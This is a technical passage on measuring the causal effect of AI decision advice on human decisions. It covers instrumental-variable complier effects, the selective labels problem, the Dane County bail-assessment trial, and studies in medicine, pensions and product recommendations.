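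A small direct effect can greatly distort the complier ratio. Suppose the alert in the first hospital also makes staff work faster, which raises recovery by 1 point among all 1,000 patients. The effect of showing rises from 2 points to 3, and the ratio from 10 points to 15, although following the advice helps compliers as much as before. A direct effect of h points on every case adds h ÷ P(complier) to the ratio, so the ratio is less reliable when the system changes fewer decisions. In Dane County, where agreement rose by only 5.6 points, the error would be about 18 times the direct effect.

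The 3-point estimate for the effect of showing the advice remains valid, as does the estimate of its effect on recorded decisions. A hospital that switches on the display will get all 3 points, whether they come from better decisions or faster work. But it would be wrong to credit the entire improvement to the cases in which the decision changed.

Recording decisions in more detail helps only partly. If a hospital recorded prompt and late treatment as separate decisions, the display would be less likely to affect patients in ways the record misses. But the display would then shift patients among three options (prompt treatment, late treatment and no treatment), and a single ratio cannot separate the effects of the different shifts.

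### When advice backfires

Monotonicity is least plausible when the instrument is the person who makes the decision. In an example from Imbens and Angrist, two officials screen applicants for a social programme. If one accepts more people overall, monotonicity requires that official to accept everyone the other would accept, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria. Displaying advice is a better instrument in this respect, because D(0) and D(1) are decisions by the same person on the same case.

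However, people sometimes react against pressure. *Tolerating defiance?* (de Chaisemartin, 2017) cites a study of daycare centres in which more parents collected their children late after the centres began to fine them for it. Similarly, a doctor who resents an insistent alert might hold off on a treatment she was about to order.

Suppose showing the advice leads to treatment for 200 compliers and prevents it for 100 contrarian cases, and treatment would raise recovery by 10 points among the compliers and 25 points among the contrarian cases. Showing the advice then gains 20 recoveries in the first group and loses 25 in the second, a net loss of 5, while 100 more patients are treated overall. Dividing the change in recoveries by the change in patients treated gives −5 points. An analyst would conclude from this ratio that the treatment is harmful, even though it helps both groups on average.

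The estimated effect of showing the advice is again correct, since the display does reduce recoveries at this hospital by 5. The rise in agreement now equals compliers minus contrarian cases, so it gives only a minimum for the number of compliers. For Dane County, the estimate of about 54 compliers becomes a minimum of about 54, before allowing for chance.

Sometimes part of the complier effect can be saved as well. With 20 contrarian cases instead of 100, the hospital gains 20 recoveries and loses 5, the number treated rises by 180, and the ratio is 8.3 points. De Chaisemartin proves that such a ratio is still the average effect for a group of compliers, here 180 of the 200, if the other 20 have the same average effect as the 20 contrarian cases, so that the two sets cancel. For a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, it is enough that the average effect among contrarian cases has the same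 sign as the ratio, which is true here but was not in the example with 100 contrarian cases. However, nobody can determine which 180 compliers the result describes.

*Testing Local Average Treatment Effect Assumptions* (Mourifié and Wan, 2014) shows that data can contradict the combination of monotonicity and a valid instrument, although Imbens and Angrist called monotonicity "fundamentally untestable". If both assumptions hold, showing advice to treat can only add patients to the treated group, so the number who are treated and die can't fall. In the first hospital, it rises from 100 to 160. If it had instead fallen to 90, and chance couldn't explain the drop, at least one assumption would have to be false. The alert might have sped up care, or some doctors might have reacted against it. Passing the test proves little, because a few contrarian cases could easily go unnoticed among many compliers.

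### Which effect to use

Economists disagree about whether complier effects are worth knowing, in a dispute that De Chaisemartin summarizes. Charles Manski and others judge an estimate by whether it can inform a choice of treatment. James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa point out that a planner deciding whether to treat a whole population needs the average effect for that population, so a complier effect may be of little use by that standard. Imbens replies that researchers should report the complier effect alongside the range of possible values for the population average. The range alone may leave out relevant information, and the complier effect at least gives an idea of the size of the effect.

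For AI advice, much of this disagreement goes away once someone says what the estimate is for. An administrator deciding whether to turn on a system needs the effect of showing the advice, which includes the doctors' mistakes and requires the fewest assumptions.

Someone who wants to improve the system also needs the complier effect. If showing the advice improves results by 2 points on average, the advice could be changing 20% of decisions and adding 10 points in each, or changing 80% and adding 2.5. In the first case, the designer might look for ways to make doctors take the advice more seriously. In the second, the advice itself needs work. Wang and Baiocchi note that an effect of zero sometimes occurs because the advice is delivered unhelpfully, not because algorithmic help lacks value.

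Neither effect can justify full automation, because a trial of the display does not show what would happen under automation to patients whose doctors override the advice. Angrist, in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Theory and Practice*, calls attempts to get from complier effects to population averages "inherently speculative". In the first hospital, 40% of the 300 patients whom doctors never treat recover. Adding the compliers' 10-point gain would predict a 50% recovery rate with treatment, which is too high in both versions of the example.

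Both effects can also change while the algorithm's recommendations stay the same. Suppose the hospital makes its alert more prominent, and doctors now treat 200 of those 300 patients. If treatment raises the recovery rate of these 200 from 40% to 45%, the effect of showing increases from 2 points to 3, while the complier effect falls from 10 points to 7.5 because the new compliers benefit less. If treatment lowers their rate to 35%, the effect of showing drops to 1 point and the complier effect to 2.5.

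McLaughlin and Spiess add that people's responses may depend on the whole rule that generates the advice, as well as on how it is explained and their experience with it. A manager may take "hire" seriously from a system that recommends few applicants and disregard it from one that recommends everyone. This makes it risky to predict a new rule's performance from a trial of an old one.

If people's responses to a recommendation did not depend on the rule that produced it, a designer could test several rules on random cases, find which recommendation worked best for each type of case, and combine those recommendations into one rule. McLaughlin and Spiess tried this with data from their hiring experiment. The combined rule was one that a group of subjects had already used, and another group had done better with a different rule. Chance may explain part of that result, but we would also expect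 it if people respond differently to the same recommendation when it comes from a different rule.

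## Measuring decisions when some outcomes are never seen

A hospital can judge advice by its effect on outcomes, because everyone wants more patients to recover. Outcomes alone are a poor guide in bail decisions, because a court could prevent nearly all new arrests and missed hearings by jailing everyone who came before it. An evaluation must therefore also count the people whom the court jailed unnecessarily.

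When a defendant stays in jail because he can't pay bail, nobody learns what he would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. Evaluating judges only on the defendants they release doesn't solve it, because a judge who released only the safest tenth of defendants would have an excellent record.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial can measure whether advice reduces both kinds of error, even though one kind never appears in the data.

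### Scoring decisions against release

For bail, D = 1 means the judge demands cash bail, and D = 0 means the judge grants a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. R uses the same coding. Y = 1 now means a bad outcome, such as a new arrest. Each decision's score depends on Y(0), the outcome that would follow a signature bond.

| | Signature bond (D = 0) | Cash bail (D = 1) |
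|---|---|---|
| No new arrest if released, Y(0) = 0 | Correct release (true negative) | Unnecessary bail (false positive) |
| New arrest if released, Y(0) = 1 | Mistaken release (false negative) | Justified bail (true positive) |

The misclassification rate is the share of all cases that fall into the two error cells.

The method requires that the recommendation be shown in randomly chosen cases and that showing it affect outcomes only through the judge's decision (exclusion). Ben-Michael and colleagues call the design single-blind because the defendant isn't supposed to know whether the judge has the recommendation. The method doesn't assume monotonicity, so the judge may sometimes react against the recommendation. It also doesn't require knowing the judge's reasons, so the judge may use private information.

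### Why the hidden errors cancel

Suppose a court randomly assigns 2,000 cases, half to be decided with the AI's advice and half without it, and everyone given cash bail stays in jail. The table shows the results without the advice and two possible results with it.

| Cases per 1,000 | Advice hidden | Advice shown, judge sorts people better | Advice shown, judge is just stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
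| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 570 | 490 |
| Released, new arrest | 140 | 110 | 110 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 | 400 |

Showing the advice prevents 30 new arrests in both versions, so its effect on outcomes is the same, even though the second judge achieves this by jailing 100 more people.

Let FN(z), FP(z) and TN(z) be the shares of false negatives, false positives and true negatives when Z = z. Two of these are visible in the records:

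FN(z) = Pr(Y = 1, D = 0 | Z = z),

TN(z) = Pr(Y = 0, D = 0 | Z = z).

FP(z) is not, because it depends on what people with cash bail would have done if released. But everyone who would stay out of trouble on release is either a true negative or a false positive, and randomization gives both arms the same share of such people, apart from chance. So

TN(1) + FP(1) = Pr(Y(0) = 0) = TN(0) + FP(0),

and rearranging gives

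FP(1) − FP(0) = TN(0) − TN(1).

In other words, each additional correct release means one less case of unnecessary bail. The change in misclassification is then

[FN(1) − FN(0)] − [TN(1) − TN(0)],

and every term in it is observable.

False negatives fall by 3 points for both judges. For the judge who sorts people better, correct releases rise by 1 point, so misclassification falls by 4 points. Correct releases fall by 7 points for the stricter judge, so misclassification rises by 4 points.

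The level of misclassification remains unknown. If 200 of the 300 people given cash bail in the hidden arm would have stayed out of trouble, the first judge's error rate falls 4 points, from 34% to 30%. If only 100 would have, it also falls 4 points, from 24% to 20%.

These figures weight the two errors equally. If someone considers unnecessary bail ℓ times as bad as a mistaken release, the second bracket gets a weight of ℓ. The stricter judge's change becomes −3 + 7ℓ, which is an improvement for that person only if ℓ is less than about 0.43.

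### Bounds on the algorithm alone

The cancellation doesn't work for AI-alone decisions, because no arm of the trial carries out every recommendation. But when the algorithm and the judge agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree.

When the algorithm recommends release and the judge demands bail, nothing in the records shows who was right, as with the loans that officers refused. For cases in the hidden arm, the algorithm's misclassification rate minus the judge's is

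Pr(R = 1, D = 0, Y = 0) − Pr(R = 1, D = 0, Y = 1)
+ Pr(R = 0, D = 1, Y(0) = 1) − Pr(R = 0, D = 1, Y(0) = 0).

The first line is observable and the second is not.

In the invented court, suppose the algorithm recommends cash bail for 400 people in each arm. Without seeing this advice, the judge releases 180 of them, of whom 120 stay out of trouble and 60 don't. The algorithm is wrong about the 120 and the judge about the 60, so the algorithm makes 60 more errors on these cases. The table shows the 600 people for whom the algorithm recommends release, using the version in which the judge sorts people better.

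| Algorithm recommends release | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 440 | 475 |
| Released, new arrest | 80 | 75 |
| Cash bail | 80 | 50 |

We can't see whether the 80 people with cash bail in the hidden arm would have been arrested again if released without it. If all of them would have stayed out of trouble, the algorithm was right and the judge wrong in all 80 cases, and the algorithm makes 20 fewer errors than the judge overall. If police would have arrested all of them again, it makes 140 more. The algorithm's misclassification rate could therefore be anywhere from 2 points lower to 14 points higher than the judge's.

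In the other arm, 475 of the 600 stayed out of trouble after release, so at least 475 in the hidden arm would have done so too. The judge released only 440 of those, so at least 35 of the 80 with cash bail did not need it. In the worst case for the algorithm, it now corrects 35 of the judge's errors, makes 45 new ones, and ends up 70 behind. This narrows the range to between −2 and +7 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate such bounds among people with similar records, average them, and prove that no tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions. The bounds are narrowest when the judge rarely demands bail against a recommendation to release. An analyst can also use data from the same trial to test an algorithm created after the trial.

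### The Dane County trial

The Dane County court randomized the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The assessment scores each person from 1 to 6 on the risks of missing court and of a new arrest. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula, the decision-making framework, combines these scores with local policy to produce the recommendation R, which is either a signature bond or cash bail.

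*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings that typically lasted three to seven minutes. One court commissioner, Jason Hanson, acted as judge in the overwhelming majority of them. He called the assessment "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. He told the researchers he would be "astonished" if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new crimes or time in jail.

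The published accuracy results come from interim data on 1,891 people arrested in the first year. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first case, partly to limit carry-over from one hearing to another. Imai and colleagues give counts from a slightly earlier version of the data, which fit the formula directly:

| | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
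| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |

False negatives fall by 1.07 points and correct releases rise by 0.67, so misclassification falls by 1.74 points. This simple estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for defendants' characteristics, find no significant change in either kind of error, overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants. They also find no sign that the judge became better at choosing which recommendations to override. The trial gives no good evidence that the printout made decisions more accurate, but it could easily have missed an improvement of a few points.

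The assessment alone would have been harsher than the judge. In the arm where he did not see the printout, the judge released 195 people for whom the assessment recommended cash bail and required cash bail from 89 for whom it recommended release. Even if none of those 89 needed bail, the assessment would have produced more unnecessary bail than the judge if at least 90 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. About 70% of all the people he released in that arm did. The 195 were probably riskier than average, but the conclusion would change only if their rate were below 46%. The full analysis confirms that the assessment has a substantially higher share of false positives than the judge.

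Whether this makes the assessment worse overall depends on the outcome and on how much weight unnecessary bail gets. For new arrests, the researchers could not show that the assessment's total error rate was higher than the judge's, except among some groups such as non-white defendants. The judge is clearly better only if unnecessary bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that the comparison is inconclusive, and the assessment is not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

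For new *violent* arrests, the threshold in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 version is only 0.35. But police arrested only about 5% of these people for a new violent crime, so by this standard almost all cash bail is unnecessary, and a system that requires it less often has a large advantage. The comparison also tests only one cut-off between release and bail, and the same risk scores might have done better with a more lenient one.

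The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, on the same cases. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the inputs to the assessment and asked for a yes-or-no decision on cash bail. It too would have imposed unnecessary bail far more often than the judge did, in every group they examined. This is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger, and Llama 3 also lacked the police officer's account of the arrest. Anyone with the trial records could repeat the test with a newer model.

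### Weak points in the trial

Defendants were more aware of the display than the method assumes. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner usually mentioned the assessment when he announced his decision in front of the defendant, and that court staff often brought it up if he did not. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), a county policy manager, adds in the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county told defendants about the study while they were in custody. Still, hearing about the assessment seems unlikely to have changed many defendants' behaviour over the following months.

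Supervision is a more serious problem. The commissioner could refer released people to the county's pretrial services office, but he rarely if ever specified how closely it should supervise them. According to Greiner and colleagues, the office followed the framework's recommended level when the printout was shown and used its own judgement when it was not. Showing the printout could therefore affect new arrests even when the bail decision stayed the same, which violates exclusion.

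The formula counts such an effect twice. Suppose that, for every 1,000 cases, better supervision prevents 10 arrests among people whom the judge would have released anyway. False negatives fall by 1 percentage point and correct releases rise by 1 percentage point, so the formula shows a 2-point improvement in the judge's accuracy even though his decisions did not change.

R is also not quite the advice that the commissioner used. He looked first at the score for missing court and the history behind it, then at pending cases and the score for new arrests. He paid less attention to the framework's recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two arms, because it measures the effect of the whole printout. But when he overrode R, he may not have been rejecting the parts of the printout that he trusted.

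Scoring the judge on new arrests may also be unfair. Wisconsin law allows a court to set bail no higher than needed to ensure the defendant returns, and the choice between a signature bond and cash depended mainly on the risk that the defendant would miss the next hearing. In their 2024 version, Ben-Michael and colleagues also examine missed hearings and again find no significant benefit from the printout.

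Cash bail is also different from detention. Some people paid it and went home, while some people with signature bonds stayed in jail because of another case or an immigration hold. A person held this way may have had no new arrest only because he was in jail, and the method would count his signature bond as a correct release.

Finally, a trial with essentially one judge can't show how others would respond. More cases would make the estimates for Hanson more precise, but a judge who trusted the framework's recommendation, or ignored the printout, might have produced different results.

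### After the interim data

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, covering all 30 months and two years of follow-up. The printout changed decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% received signature bonds when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

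New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, and violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. The summary compares outcomes but does not score decisions against Y(0), so the accuracy results still depend on the interim data, which cover about 40% of the cases in the trial.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the assessment may not have predicted risk well in Dane County. Among people who spent time out of jail, those with high risk scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. Second, bail may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not another, for example on a signature bond but not on low cash bail.

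The second explanation also gives a reason to doubt how Ben-Michael and colleagues score decisions. If a man would commit a new crime whether or not he had to post bail, their method counts demanding cash from him as correct because Y(0) = 1, even though the demand doesn't prevent the crime. They acknowledge that the right decision may depend on Y(1) as well as Y(0), and say that using both would require stronger assumptions.

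### Safe, preventable and risky cases

Imai and colleagues had already tried this with the same trial. They used principal stratification, which groups people by what would happen under each decision. Safe people would not commit misconduct under either decision. Preventable cases would commit misconduct if released on a signature bond but not if given cash bail. Risky people would commit misconduct either way. Useful advice would lead the judge to require cash bail more often in preventable cases and less often for safe people. For risky people, cash bail would impose its burdens without preventing the misconduct.

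Because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person, estimating the size of each group requires two assumptions that the accuracy comparison does not need.

One assumption is that cash bail never causes misconduct. This rules out a fourth group, people who would commit misconduct if given cash bail but not if released on a signature bond, perhaps because they lost their jobs after a week in jail. With only three groups, the share of risky people is Pr(Y(1) = 1), the share of preventable cases is Pr(Y(0) = 1) − Pr(Y(1) = 1), and everyone else is safe.

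The other assumption is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave. Without it, the outcomes of people who received cash bail don't show how the others would have behaved under cash bail. In the interim data, new arrests followed about 29% of signature bonds and 23% of cash bail decisions. If the judge had chosen at random, these figures would imply that 23% of people were risky, 6% preventable and 71% safe. But he presumably demanded cash from people who seemed more dangerous, so more than 29% of all defendants would be arrested again on signature bonds and fewer than 23% with cash bail. The preventable share would then be larger than 6%. Danser and colleagues' estimate of 5% could be too low for the same reason if it depends on a similar assumption.

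Imai and colleagues improve on this crude calculation by adjusting for recorded characteristics. To estimate the printout's effect on decisions in preventable cases, they give more weight to people whose characteristics make their cases likely to be preventable, and they do the same for the other two groups. But they did not have the officer's sworn account or what the lawyers said in court, so they could not adjust for either. The assumption therefore requires that the judge's private information not help him predict how people would behave, although such information is one of the main reasons to leave the decision to a judge. Their sensitivity analysis checks how far the results would change if unrecorded factors had influenced both the decision and the outcome.

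Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were hints that the printout made him more lenient towards women in all three groups and stricter towards men in the risky group, which would mean more bail where it prevents nothing. But only 400 of the 1,891 people were women, and the later accuracy analysis showed no significant effect for either sex. Imai and colleagues also concluded that the assessment's recommendations may be too severe unless a community considers new offences very harmful. This agrees with Ben-Michael and colleagues, who found a higher share of unnecessary bail without assuming anything about how the judge decided.

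## Advice that matches what the person would have done anyway

The Dane County trial can show how much of the judge's agreement with the assessment came from seeing the printout, though it could not establish whether the printout improved his decisions. Most evaluations of AI advice have no cases in which the advice was hidden. They report how often people accepted the advice, and that figure includes all the cases in which people would have made the same decision without it.

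*Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 65 specialists about patients with bacteria in their blood. The doctors saw laboratory results together with an AI system's choice of antibiotic. The AI's choice matched the doctor's own in 87.8% of 90 evaluations. The study, three of whose authors work for the vendor, presents this as a sign of the system's usefulness, but nobody recorded what the doctors would have prescribed from the laboratory results alone. The study also reports AI-guided changes of treatment in 68.9% of cases. New laboratory results are themselves a reason to change antibiotics, so many of those changes might have happened without the AI.

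Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn that people's agreement with an AI does not show how its advice influenced them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with German market listings, still counts participants as following the AI whenever their verdict matches its advice. By that measure, a system that recommends only the obvious will look very influential, and a developer who uses acceptance as a training reward will push the system toward obvious recommendations.

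### The caused share of agreement

A better measure is the share of agreement that the advice caused. Among cases in which the person saw the advice and the decision matched it, this is the fraction in which the unaided decision would have been different:

caused share = P(D(0) ≠ R, D(1) = R) ÷ P(D(1) = R).

The share of matches caused by the advice is the share of compliers divided by the share of matches. Under monotonicity, the share of compliers equals the rise in agreement when the advice is shown. In the hospital with 1,000 patients, 200 of the 700 matches were compliers, so the advice caused 29% of the matches.

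Ben-Michael and colleagues give the Dane County counts separately for each recommendation, so we can calculate the caused share for each. In the last column, we assume there were no contrarian cases.

| Recommendation | Judge agreed, printout hidden | Judge agreed, printout shown | Caused share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 4% |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 16% |
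| Both | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 7% |

Overall agreement rose by 5.6 points, so the printout caused about 7% of the matching decisions (5.6 ÷ 75.5). The standard error is 2.0 points, so that share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The judge would have made the other 93% or so without the printout.

Much of that agreement can be explained by the judge and the assessment both usually favouring release. The judge released 75% of people without the printout, and the assessment recommended release for 64%. If his decisions had been unrelated to its recommendations, the two would still have matched in 57% of cases.

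The printout seems to have mattered more when it recommended cash bail, which the judge was already less inclined to impose. The difference is uncertain because the 8.3-point rise for cash bail has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, but advice plausibly has more room to change decisions when it conflicts with someone's usual practice. An acceptance rate would give the opposite impression, because the judge accepted far more of the recommendations to release.

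### Movements in both directions

If there were contrarian cases, the 5.6-point rise is a net change and gives only a minimum for the share of compliers.

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, illustrate how a small net change can hide many changed decisions. They use invented numbers for doctors who read 1,000 scans for cancer, and compare each decision made with AI to the one made without it. The AI changes 195 decisions, but the number of scans called suspicious falls only from 325 to 320. Of the changed decisions, 115 go from wrong to right and 80 from right to wrong, so the number of correct readings rises only from 765 to 800.

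The larger movements matter to anyone accountable for the decisions. The 195 changes include 25 cancers that doctors find only because of the AI and 10 that they miss only because of it. Hospitals routinely investigate missed cancers but seldom investigate correct diagnoses. Lehner and Yeo assume that hospitals reviewing these cases would attribute 80% of the misses to the AI but only 1% of the finds. A hospital might therefore reject a system that helps its patients overall.

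The Dane County counts limit how large such movements could have been. The judge disagreed with 30.1% of hidden recommendations, so the printout cannot have won him over in more than 30.1% of cases. For agreement to rise by only 5.6 points, it would then also have had to drive him away in 24.5% of cases, which is every case in which he overrode it. In general, if agreement is h with the advice hidden and s with it shown,

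s − h ≤ P(complier) ≤ the smaller of s and 1 − h,

where the lower limit is zero if agreement falls. Dividing by s puts the caused share between 7% and 40%, before allowing for chance. Calculating the limits separately for each recommendation lowers the maximum only to 37%.

The true figure is probably near the lower end, since the judge called the assessment his best tool and had little reason to go against it. Each additional percentage point of contrarian cases means one more point of compliers. If 2% of cases were contrarian, 7.6% would be compliers and the caused share would be 10%. An analyst can also look for groups of defendants for whom the judge agreed with the assessment less often when he saw the printout. A drop too large to be chance would show that contrarian cases exist.

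### Finding out what the person would have decided

Asking people afterwards what they would have done without the advice is unreliable. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate their unaided accuracy and, after learning of an AI error, to believe wrongly that they would have avoided it. Researchers therefore use a control group for whom recommendations are generated but not shown, record a first judgement before the advice appears, or predict the decision from past ones.

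Silent recommendations have the great advantage of not changing how the person works, but they reveal only averages. In Dane County, that leaves a wide range of possible values, from 7% to 40%.

Some studies look for case-by-case answers by giving the same case to reviewers with and without AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) does this with a tool for checking whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant fails to respond. It counts over-reliance when an assisted reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation and an unassisted reviewer got the same case right. If these are different people, some of the mismatches will come from differences between reviewers rather than from the AI.

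Researchers can avoid this problem by having each person answer first, then see the advice and revise if they wish. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence. It lets researchers count changed answers instead of matches. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) does this with its "switch fraction", the proportion of cases in which participants changed their first answer to the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases in which the first answer already matched the AI's, because researchers can't infer reliance from them.

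But committing to an answer may change how people use the advice that follows. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded a diagnosis first.

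Radiologists who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's assessment rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that initially disagreed with the AI. In 47 of these revisions, they added a finding that the AI had flagged, which implies that they had reported roughly 61% of flagged findings before seeing its assessment. By this measure, the AI raised the share of flagged findings they reported by 4 points. If the group that saw the assessment from the start would also have reported 61% without it, the AI raised their share by 10 points. The groups were small and the 6-point difference could be chance, but a study that records a first judgement before showing the advice may seriously underestimate the advice's influence in a hospital that displays it from the start.

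Less influence from the AI is not necessarily worse. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% versus 96%). A hospital might reasonably adopt the two-step procedure for that reason, and a two-step study would then measure the AI's effect as the hospital uses it.

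### Ear diseases and unstable first judgements

First judgements also vary from one occasion to the next. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees each diagnosed 100 images without help, then diagnosed them again three months later while shown an AI's prediction, giving 1,300 pairs of readings.

The first reading differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and the clinicians adopted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of them. Overall, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong, which raised accuracy from 64% to 90%. The published counts imply that the final diagnosis matched the AI's in about 89% of cases. The first reading had differed in about a third of those matches, so the AI appears to have caused a far larger share of the matches than in Dane County.

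Clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones at the second reading. In 33 of these cases, the first diagnosis had already matched the AI's. The AI recommended the same diagnosis the clinician had made three months earlier, but the clinician chose another. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to ordinary variation between readings. The changes affected about 4% of the first readings that were correct and matched the AI.

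The same variation must have produced some of the 395 acceptances. A clinician who misread an image on a bad day might have corrected the mistake on a second look even without the AI's advice, but the study would count the correction as accepting that advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with an AI were more likely to adopt its answer if they had been less confident in their own. Less confident people may also be more likely to change their minds without advice.

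Everyone in the ear study read the images without AI first, so practice and memory of the images could also have helped. A gain of 26 points is too large to dismiss as variation, but a group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the gain came from practice and memory.

### Pension portfolios

The problem also arises in decisions that aren't yes-or-no. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Participants then saw an AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own. To measure the distance between two portfolios, the researchers squared the difference in each product's share, added the squares and took the square root.

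The average distance from the recommendation fell from 0.52 to 0.41. But a participant's final distance depended mostly on their starting distance. Someone who began 0.10 farther away than a similar participant finished about 0.09 farther away. Ranking people by how close their final portfolios were to the recommendation would therefore mainly identify those who had agreed with the AI beforehand.

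The advice could still have had a large effect, since everyone could have moved by the same amount. After receiving it, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation on average. However, there was no comparison group that could revise without advice, so we can't rule out that some participants would have made changes anyway.

The experiment also randomly assigned each participant an aggressive or a conservative recommendation. Changes that people would have made anyway should be the same on average in both groups, so they cancel out when the groups are compared. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the groups' final portfolios. This figure compares the effects of two pieces of advice, so it doesn't measure how either group would have invested without any.

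### Predictions and Amazon clicks

An organization that has already switched its system on for everyone may have only old records of decisions made without it. It can train a model on those records to predict what people would have decided since then without the system. This requires no experiment, but practice may have changed, and the model lacks the person's private information.

Even an accurate model can mislead analysts who treat its best guess as the unaided decision. In Dane County, the judge demanded cash in 43% of the cases where a recommendation to do so was hidden. A model given only this rate would predict release in every such case. An analyst would then credit the printout with all 173 of the cash decisions that matched a visible recommendation, although the judge would have made about 145 of them anyway. Using the 43% as a probability avoids this error, but again gives only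 an average.

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) used existing records to estimate how many clicks on Amazon's product recommendations led to pages that shoppers would have visited anyway. A shopper who views winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, for example, might otherwise have searched for a hat. The researchers call this a convenience click, as opposed to a causal click, which leads to a page the shopper would not otherwise have visited.

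Their data covered 2.1 million users over nine months in 2013 and 2014. They looked for products whose visits suddenly jumped to at least five times the usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed nearly constant. Steady direct visits suggest that demand for the recommended products hadn't changed, so any extra clicks on them came from more people seeing the recommendations.

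Suppose a product usually gets 100 visits and 12 recommendation clicks a day. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The extra 1,000 visits brought 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the usual 100 visits would produce 3 causal clicks, so the other 9 of the 12 were convenience clicks. Across more than 4,000 products, Sharma and colleagues found a rate of about 3% and concluded that only about a quarter of recommendation clicks were causal.

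The estimate is valid only if visitors during a surge respond to recommendations as other visitors do. People who arrive because of a television appearance may want only one book, which would make the causal share look too small. The products were also unusually popular, and e-books were overrepresented. The effect of the whole system could be smaller than the estimate, though, because the method considers one product page at a time, and shoppers would probably search more if Amazon removed every recommendation.

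Recommendations accounted for about 30% of page views in the data. If they caused a quarter of those views, they generated roughly 8% of traffic. A randomized trial that Sharma and colleagues cite gives this estimate some support. It found that recommendations on a Latin American shopping site increased page views per user by 5 to 9%.

### What redundant advice is worth

When shoppers click on a recommendation for a product they would have found anyway, the click still saves them a search. Advice that changes no decisions could likewise save a doctor time, but this needs to be measured. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start felt more strongly that it made them faster than those who first committed to their own assessment. Yet their median time per X-ray was 139 seconds, against 152 for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the average times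 were almost identical. In the ear study, the median reading took 3 seconds with or without AI.

Agreement can also justify greater confidence. If a doctor is right about 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses, an AI is right about 90% and their errors are independent, they will be right 97% of the time when they agree. A doctor might then reasonably skip a second opinion. But an AI trained on doctors' past diagnoses may share their mistakes, which would make agreement weaker evidence. People may also check less carefully once an AI has agreed with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

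Advice can leave a record of reasons that a supervisor or an appeal court can examine. The Dane County commissioner took the assessment seriously and mentioned it to defendants in court, but in most cases where he agreed with its recommendation, he would have made the same decision without it. A reviewer who treated the assessment as the reason for such a decision would overlook what had already persuaded him.

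## Judges' overrides in bail, sentencing and parole

An override shows that a judge disagreed with an algorithm's recommendation, but it doesn't show which was right. The judge may know something that wasn't in the algorithm's inputs, such as that the defendant has just started drug treatment. She may be misjudging the risk. Or she may accept the algorithm's risk estimate but want to release more or fewer people than its designers did.

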